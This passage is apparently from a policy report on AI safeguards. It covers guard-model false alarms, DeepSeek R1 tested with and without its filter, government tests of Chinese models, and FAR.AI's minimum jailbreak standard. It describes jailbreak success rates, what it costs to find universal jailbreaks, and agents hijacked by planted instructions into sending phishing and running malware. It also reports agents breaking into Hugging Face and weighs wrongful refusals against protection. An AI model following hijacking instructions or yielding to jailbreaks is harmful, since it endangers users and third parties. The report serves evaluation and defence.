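| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 53.4 |

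WildGuard is nearly as good as Qwen3Guard in English but far worse in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor in all three languages, so a developer cannot assume that a newer version is better.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard model catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. Most of the flags are wrong, despite the guard's low error rate, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

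How bad this gets depends on the rate of false alarms. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.25% | 250 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |

The 2% figure matches *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), in which Llama Guard correctly classified 98% of harmless prompts. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found far fewer false alarms: Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 0.25% of the queries in each of five harmless collections. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but with so few prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%.

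Reviewing the 2,088 flags in the example takes about 70 hours at two minutes each. If the 100,000 requests arrive in a day, the developer needs about nine full-time reviewers, who will spend nearly all their time on innocent messages. Blocking flagged messages automatically avoids this work but turns away 1,998 innocent users, some of whom will complain or leave.

A developer without nine reviewers will be tempted to raise the threshold so that the guard flags only the messages it scores as most likely to be harmful. Suppose it then catches 60% of harmful requests and flags 0.2% of harmless ones. That makes about 260 flags, which one person can read in nine hours, and 23% of them are correct. The developer sees fewer flags and a larger share of correct ones, but 40 harmful requests now get through instead of 10, and none of them appears in the log of flags.

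*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that guards in live use run at low false-alarm rates, and that some catch much less harm at those rates. One guard that reasons before it answers gave almost every message a score of 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold for flagging a message. When the researchers limited its false alarms to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

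Choosing a good threshold also requires knowing how common harmful requests are, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that developers often don't know this. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to check only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. If 1% of requests are harmful instead of 0.1%, and a guard catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, almost half of the requests it flags are harmful.

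### How many developers use a guard

Nobody knows how many deployed open-weight models run behind a guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls guards "widely adopted" but gives no figures. Download counts would show interest at most, since a researcher may download a guard many times without deploying it, and a company may serve millions of customers from one download. Lists of the software that projects depend on would be better evidence, but they would not show whether a guard's flags ever blocked anything.

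Surveys would have to ask people what they do, because opinions can be misleading. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with computer security staff about language models. Nearly all suggested having a model look up reliable documents to guard against errors, but only one reported doing it. The interviews did not concern guard models, but the same gap between advice and practice could easily exist there.

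Internet scans offer some indirect evidence. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) spent a year looking for publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, and found 152,137 addresses. None of the ten most common models was a guard, but the scan can't measure guard use because those ten made up only about a third of all the models observed, and a guard could also run on a separate machine.

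The study found that, for each of five known security flaws, fewer than 3% of the affected addresses upgraded to a fixed version during the period studied. Operators who don't install free security fixes are probably not adjusting a guard's threshold either. They could easily install a guard, though, since Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a single command for installing gpt-oss-safeguard.

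SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a similar scan, which found 175,108 machines. At least 201 of them, about one in 900, used standard instructions that remove a model's safety restrictions. The count is a minimum because the scan could detect only some of the instructions. The scan did not count guard models.

The strongest evidence concerns single deployments. *OneShield* (2025) describes IBM's use of a filter on InstructLab, a project that lets the public contribute training material for language models. The filter flags suspicious contributions and holds them until a person has checked them. This is clear evidence that the filter was used, though it comes from the filter's own makers. The deployment also included a human reviewer, which developers don't get by downloading the filter.

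### Toolkits for testing models

Developers can also use free software to test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute published Inspect, one of the best-known toolkits, in 2024. A developer chooses a set of tasks and connects a model, and Inspect runs the tasks and scores the results. Small developers don't have to build their own testing software, and outsiders can repeat the same test.

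The result shows how one version of a model, with particular settings, did on particular tasks, but not whether a bad score would have changed anything. xAI got a poor result for Grok 4.20 from another free tool, Petri, but no limit applied to that result. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) describes pre-release testing as a way to inform deployment decisions. If nobody has to make such a decision, staff may still learn something from the test, but it protects users only if someone chooses to act on it. A developer could get much more from the same software by writing down beforehand which score would delay the release and who would have to enforce the delay.

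### What small developers and their customers get

A guard can make a large difference for a developer that would otherwise have no filter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a chatbot with and without Jev, a guard that screens prompts. The chatbot answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2%) without the guard and 17 (2.4%) with it. Wrongful refusals also rose, from 3 to 27 of 250 safe prompts. The prompts came from well-known public collections, so the benefit in real use is probably smaller, but even half of it would be worthwhile.

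Such a developer already takes little care, so the guard is unlikely to make it more reckless. But customers who hear that its chatbot uses Llama Guard may trust it because they have heard of Meta, even though Meta has no control over how the developer set up the guard. Customers usually can't tell which version is running, what threshold it uses, or whether anyone reviews what it flags. A school in South-East Asia might reasonably let pupils use the chatbot unsupervised because it has Llama Guard, without knowing that the guard works less well in their language.

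In the toy model of risk compensation, suppose that a guard covers 40% of expected harm and stops 90% of that. Total risk falls unless customers' extra trust raises harm by more than 56%. If the developer loosens the threshold until the guard stops only 60%, the break-even point drops to 32%, but customers have no reason to trust the guard less because its name stays the same.

Free guards probably reduce risk when the alternative is no filter and customers don't rely on the guard for anything serious. They are more likely to hide risk when a hospital or school trusts a familiar name instead of doing its own checks. Developers could make this less likely fairly easily by publishing the guard's version, policy and threshold, and what happens to flagged messages. Shared benchmarks of safeguards would help customers compare those details.

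Even a well-run guard protects only the service it is attached to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs a filter on its own service, but that filter doesn't protect people who download its models and run them without one.

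## DeepSeek's safety tests and the users who download its models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek also ran it on its own service behind a filter. The company later tested R1 with and without the filter and published both sets of results, which show how much of the service's safety depends on the filter.

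*Nature* published the results in September 2025, in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, well after the model's release. Some of the benchmark scores date from April, when people had already been downloading R1 for three months.

### How DeepSeek's filter works

DeepSeek calls its filter a "risk control system". After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords that often appear in unsafe conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a review prompt. V3 checks the answer against eleven rules and lists any it breaks. The system then decides whether to retract the answer.

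Checking keywords first reduces the number of conversations V3 has to review, but a dangerous question worded to avoid the keywords never reaches V3.

The rules cover weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, invented personal data, and bad medical or financial advice. Some seem to be based more on Chinese regulation. For example, answers must comply with "local policies" and must not teach people how to get around network restrictions. DeepSeek published the whole review prompt in the paper, but not the keyword list.

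### R1 with and without the filter

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, from terrorism to marital infidelity, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test, adding jailbreak prompts drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

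| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
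| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies ran. With its filter, R1 resisted jailbreaks better than any of these rivals. Without it, R1 gave 20 times as many unsafe answers and was by far the worst model in the table. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base, and V3 did much better without a filter, so R1's weakness must come from its later training.

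Oddly, the filtered R1 gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them. Jailbreak prompts probably contain many words on the keyword list, and the first rule in V3's review prompt is to look out for manipulation. A new jailbreak that avoided those words might succeed more often.

The filter also removed some good answers. On plain questions, refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, while the share of answers that were both safe and relevant fell from about 69% to 64%.

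R1 averaged 95.0 on six public safety benchmarks with the filter and 85.9 without it, compared with 94.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The whole drop came from HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3 to 35.0 without the filter. DeepSeek blamed the weak HarmBench result on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. But when the graders ignored R1's visible reasoning and judged only its final answers, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0. Much of the unsafe material was therefore in the reasoning, which people who run the model themselves can read.

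DeepSeek's commentary sometimes fails to distinguish between results with the filter and results without it. For example, it says that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about crime. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions with the filter, fewer than any other company's model, but to 28.9% without it, the most of any model tested. The sentence would mislead somebody planning to download R1, although the table next to it gives the correct figures.

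### What comes with the download

People who download R1 get its refusal training, which has some value. Even without the filter, R1 gave a safe answer or a refusal to three quarters of the plain questions. DeepSeek also tested it in 50 languages, with five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. The unfiltered R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points, about the same as GPT-4o, and at least 60% in every language. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training.

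Downloaders can also copy the review prompt from the paper and run it on a downloaded copy of V3. They have to write their own keyword list, build the software that retracts answers, and pay for the computing power to run V3. A company that can afford to run the full R1 can probably afford to run V3 too, since the two models are about the same size.

Using V3 as the reviewer makes much less sense for the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and V3 has 671 billion, so the reviewer would be about 450 times the size of the chatbot. A small guard model would be more sensible. DeepSeek's safety report gives no results for any of the six, so their users can't look up how the models behave without a filter.

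DeepSeek acknowledged the main problem, which is that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because copies that people run themselves have no such filter. It advised developers who offer R1 as a service to build their own. The advice is in an appendix to a long technical paper, and DeepSeek cannot make anyone follow it.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own tests in the same month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, was the most secure of the three, but it responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

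CAISI also tested whether agents could be hijacked by instructions planted in material they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. DeepSeek's safety report included no such test. DeepSeek's filter would probably not help much, because it looks for keywords in the user's question and a hijacker's instructions are usually elsewhere, such as in an email.

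CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek does not seem to have replied publicly.

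Even so, the jailbreak result is believable, because DeepSeek's own figure for the unfiltered R1 was nearly as bad. The two tests used different versions of the model, different prompts and different scoring, so the close match is partly luck. Others had reached similar conclusions months earlier. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites tests by Cisco and Enkrypt AI that found serious weaknesses in R1, and it also assessed the model using a Chinese government safety standard.

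The comparison with American models is harder to interpret. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, with the developers' filters switched on for safeguard tests, but downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. It warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. If CAISI did the same in 2025, its 94% figure is for a downloaded R1 and is weak evidence about DeepSeek's app. The comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to rent an American model or download a Chinese one, but it is a poor measure of how much effort each developer put into safety.

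People who downloaded DeepSeek's models did not get its best protection against jailbreaks, but they did get some of its other restrictions. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that this censorship appeared to be built into the weights that users download.

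### Safety results for later Chinese models

CAISI has continued to evaluate Chinese models, but has not always reported on their safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Report published | Findings on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | September 2025 | Responded to 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | December 2025 | None reported |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | None reported |
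| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Refused most malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building attacks |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Did not stop the model attempting to build attacks |

CAISI reported capability, censorship and downloads for Kimi K2 Thinking, but only capability and cost for V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). It found V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two months. It also found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so CAISI does publish results that favour Chinese companies. But CAISI has not published a figure showing whether DeepSeek's weights have become harder to jailbreak since R1-0528.

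The developers have not clearly filled this gap. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability. There is little public sign that DeepSeek tested V4 both with and without a filter, as it had done before. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, gave downloaders something more practical in Qwen3Guard, a filter they can install without rebuilding it. Outside tests are scarce too. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, says that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist".

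GLM-5.2 shows that downloaded weights can be fairly robust. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treated these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not alter the weights.

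The good result on hijacking may matter most to people who download the model. Almost all of them have a reason to keep its resistance to hijacking, because it protects them from other people, whereas malicious users want to remove the refusals that protect others from them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 raised more concern about misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the planned deadline for releasing the weights. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models did considerably better. But those models normally have filters, which the evaluators switched off for this test, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

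To limit who could use its next model for hacking, Z.ai then planned to restrict sensitive features to vetted security partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. According to NIST, Z.ai released the model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights later. Publishing the weights largely defeated the vetting, because a company can vet users only while it controls access to the model.

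The refusals did not hold up well either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which produced the study, sells a competing model and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous.

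Evaluators with less at stake have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is capable, but this doesn't show how weak its safeguards are. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security research firm, saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The same abilities help defenders. At launch, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects.

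*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found that the DeepSeek and Qwen families' risk scores for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons rose and then fell, and that reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2 December 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The open-weight models might have done worst because of weaker training or because they lacked a filter. A developer can fix weak training before releasing the weights, but only the person who runs a downloaded model can put a filter around it.

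### Commitments and a framework in China

In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, to be open about the models' capabilities and limits, and to set up internal safety teams. DeepSeek's safety report is a real, if late, example of the first two. Z.ai has said nothing about GLM-5.2's safeguards, which seems inconsistent with its promise of openness.

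In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets "red lines" that a model should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

The laboratory has kept using it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, added 17 complex hacking scenarios and tested models for manipulation and deception. It also studied how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. When just 1–5% of the training data was bad, models became dishonest in unrelated areas too, which matters to anyone who retrains a downloaded model.

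This is good evidence that a Chinese research institute is following through. It is much weaker evidence that the companies are, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no frameworks of their own in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute presented inadequate safety as a global problem rather than a regional one.

### The effect of publishing the tests

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how many unsafe answers come from unfiltered copies. Suppose people make 1,000 jailbreak attempts on R1, 900 of them on DeepSeek's service and 100 on copies without a filter. The service would give about 39 unsafe answers and the copies about 86. The copies would then produce more than two thirds of the unsafe answers from a tenth of the attempts. The real share may be higher, because people with a bad purpose have a reason to choose an unfiltered copy.

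By the same figures, a company that offers R1 to customers could cut unsafe answers from 86 to about 4 in every 100 jailbreak attempts by building an equally good filter. DeepSeek contributed to safety by giving such companies a tested design and a ready-made review prompt. An attacker could use the same prompt to practise against V3 at home, but would still have to guess the keywords. Nobody knows how many companies built the filter, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

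Publishing the unfiltered results also showed careful readers that R1 needs a filter, and let outsiders check an American government claim against DeepSeek's own data.

The false assurance comes from the filtered results. Someone may hear that a paper in *Nature* found R1 about as safe as Claude. That was roughly true of DeepSeek's service in 2025, but they may easily assume it also applies to a copy on their own computer or to another company's chatbot that runs on R1. This mistake could affect many people, since CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

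DeepSeek could easily have prevented much of the confusion by putting the 85.9% figure and a working copy of the filter on the model's download page.

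## Minimum standards built from safeguards already in use

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has probably made the most direct attempt to spread the leading developers' safeguards to other developers. In July 2026 it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists widely known kinds of jailbreak that any leading model should withstand. Some developers already run defences that stop these jailbreaks, so FAR.AI argues that the others have little excuse not to.

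### What the standard requires

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard and the reasons for it. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably get it to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Developers can choose how to meet this standard. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. These include separate filters on questions and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. A developer that copied only the filters would be adopting the practice in part, and Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can often get past text filters. Having filters would not be enough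 to pass, however, because the test measures whether attacks succeed. Published frameworks and free guard models lack this check on partial adoption.

FAR.AI calls the standard a floor. A model that fails it is clearly behind its competitors, which already block the same attacks. Passing is much less informative, because the standard leaves out the more powerful and expensive attacks, many kinds of harm, and every danger other than misuse.

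The minimum standard may also be harder to meet than it sounds. Timm and colleagues write that developers can meet it "simply" by using defences that others have described publicly, but they also report that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A developer that starts later can avoid some of the earlier mistakes, but it still has to pay for computing power and do its own testing.

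### The test of four models

In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against four companies' flagship models. It generated 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. An attack counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

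| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Google's result is the surprising one, because Google DeepMind's framework was among the most complete in METR's comparison but evidently did not guarantee strong safeguards.

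The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, and it would have been higher if FAR.AI had searched longer and still found nothing.

Many working attacks could also remain undiscovered even if 1,000 random attempts all fail. That result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work, but the standard's list allows more than 100 million variations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

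FAR.AI used software to judge the models' answers and compared its verdicts with human judgements of 600 answers. The software missed 24% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2% of the failed ones as successes, so the test probably undercounted jailbreaks. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so some might not have helped a real attacker. Timm and colleagues doubt that this could explain such a large gap between models. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, which gives it expertise but also business relationships with the industry it ranks.

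FAR.AI's own summary slightly overstates its findings. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the technical report, however, $58 is the cost of an attack that works reliably in at least one area. None of the 500 chosen attacks worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Changes by the weaker developers

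Grok 4.5 resisted biology attacks better than the earlier Grok 4.3, on which ten of the chosen attacks had worked reliably in that area. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. xAI seems to have fixed the problem it was paying most attention to, since biological weapons were a main concern of its framework and filters. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models had already withstood every attack.

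xAI has since released two more models, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, which the July test could not cover. Google's newer model has results from a different test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, it was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and about 50 on Astra. Google was therefore still behind OpenAI on this measure, though the figures can't show how much it had improved since July.

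### The weakest-link calculation

FAR.AI bases its case for a common minimum standard on the weakest-link argument that an attacker who can switch models freely only has to pay the cost of breaking the cheapest one. Its results give this cost in dollars, and the table shows what happens to it if a weak model becomes as hard to break as the two strong ones.

| Change | Lowest cost among the four models |
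|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| Only Gemini improves | $58 |
| Only Grok improves | $278 |
| Both improve | More than $14,000 |

If Google acts alone, the attacker's cost doesn't change. If xAI acts alone, it rises by $220, which would hardly deter anyone planning a serious attack. If both act, it rises at least 240-fold.

Each company can therefore argue that improving its own model is nearly pointless while the other's stays weak. Some frameworks use the same reasoning to justify relaxing safeguards to match a rival. A standard that applies to both companies avoids this problem, because most of the benefit comes only when the last weak developer complies.

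The calculation is a simplification, because the cost of breaking a model differs by type of harm. Breaking Grok 4.5 to get help with cyberattacks cost only $24, but Grok may not have been the weakest model for biological weapons. A regulator would need to do the calculation separately for each type of harm.

### Attackers who do not switch, and open-weight models

Some attackers won't try every model, because they give up after a few refusals or attract attention by trying too often. Suppose there are four models and 100 people who want to misuse one. Sixty will try all four if necessary, and the other 40 will try only one, with ten choosing each model. For simplicity, assume that strong safeguards always stop misuse and weak ones never do.

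| Change | People who succeed | People who succeed if a weak open-weight model is also available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| One weak model improves | 70 | 70 |
| Both weak models improve | 0 | 60 |

When one developer improves its model's safeguards, it stops the ten people who would have tried only that model. So one company's improvement is worth more than the weakest-link calculation suggests, particularly if the company has many users.

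The last column shows a more serious problem. If the 60 determined people can download a capable model with weak safeguards, they succeed whatever the four companies do. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested such a model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for FAR.AI (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). It gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests, but on as many as 99.4% when the testers used a jailbreak. Someone who asked it a few dangerous questions directly would probably conclude that it was very safe.

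The standard therefore mainly protects abilities that the best closed models have and downloadable ones lack. In cyberattacks, that advantage may be small. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 12 of 100 hacking exercises, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have refused some exercises it could have completed. Strong safeguards on a closed model still delay misuse, but only until open-weight models catch up.

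The standard covers only harms from misuse. OpenAI's flagship model passed FAR.AI's test in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No user had jailbroken those agents, so even perfect protection against jailbreaks would not have prevented the break-in.

### GovAI's proposal for biological misuse

A model that refused every question would meet FAR.AI's standard but would be useless to scientists. To address this, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how often their safeguards wrongly block harmless requests, alongside how well the safeguards perform on shared benchmarks in each category of biological risk. Developers would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do.

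GovAI's proposal covers fewer harms than FAR.AI's but requires more detail about each model. Companies often offer one model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI would have them report on every major version of the service, much as DeepSeek did for R1 with and without its filter. GovAI also recommends that developers strengthen safeguards as a model becomes more useful for biological weapons, before it crosses the next formal threshold. Vetted researchers could have looser restrictions if the developer supervised them in other ways.

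The report acknowledges that current tests focus on the model and miss other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a system of "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these and show which kinds of attacker a service can stop. This would be far more informative than a pass or fail, but the design is only preliminary, whereas FAR.AI's standard already has results.

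### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. It uses four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreaks. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer.

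The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without a filter. This is a fair way to estimate what a determined attacker would face, but a business that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter will be better protected than the score suggests.

The index gives a score but no pass mark, so it is more useful to a customer choosing between models than to a regulator setting a minimum. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that refused every direct request but complied with every jailbreak would fail FAR.AI's standard, but could still get a middling score on an index that tests both.

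Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, with support from companies including Naver and AI21. Several of these companies make models themselves. They know what business customers worry about, but they also have a stake in which harms the list includes.

None of these measures shows how much damage a particular jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common severity rating, similar to the one security researchers use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating would be based on what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. With such a rating, FAR.AI could distinguish a jailbreak that produces a usable attack from one that produces convincing nonsense.

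### OpenAI's proposal for checks before development

OpenAI wants shared checks to apply earlier, before companies build more capable systems. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

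Such checks could cover dangers that FAR.AI's test misses, including accidents during training and testing. OpenAI suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company didn't propose a level for that limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh for an opening proposal, but a careless developer could endorse the proposal today without changing anything.

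OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten possible next words or word fragments. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's figures and welcoming the idea of shared measures, but he thought perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is measured after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the second, in which the model learns skills such as writing code. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while staying at the same perplexity.

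A harder problem is deciding which safeguards are sufficient. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a similar plan, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects this to become a form of safetywashing, in which companies carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

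Westover's criticism applies much less to FAR.AI's standard, because a jailbreak either works or it doesn't. The standard is this clear because it covers much less than a model's overall safety.

### Selling a pass as proof of safety

FAR.AI says that a good result is "not a certificate of safety", but it can't control how other people use the result. A salesperson could truthfully tell a hospital that a model had passed an independent test of its safeguards against biological weapons. The hospital might take this as evidence that the model gives safe medical advice, which FAR.AI did not test.

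FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement. This would give xAI and Google a strong commercial reason to improve. It would also make the standard something like a certificate, since officials who have confirmed that a developer meets it have less reason to ask further questions. If every developer met it, the public might see less need for stronger rules, as people did in the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes.

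Governments could limit the damage by treating a failed test as grounds for rejecting a model, while still requiring other checks for models that pass. They should also require a new test for each version of a model. Grok's safeguards improved in only one area between two versions released within a few months of each other.

### Training to the test

FAR.AI has described the kinds of attack it uses, so developers can train their models to resist them, which is largely the purpose. If a model learns to resist thousands of varied jailbreaks that real attackers use, it is safer. By contrast, a model could score well on MASK, the honesty test in xAI's framework, without becoming any easier to control.

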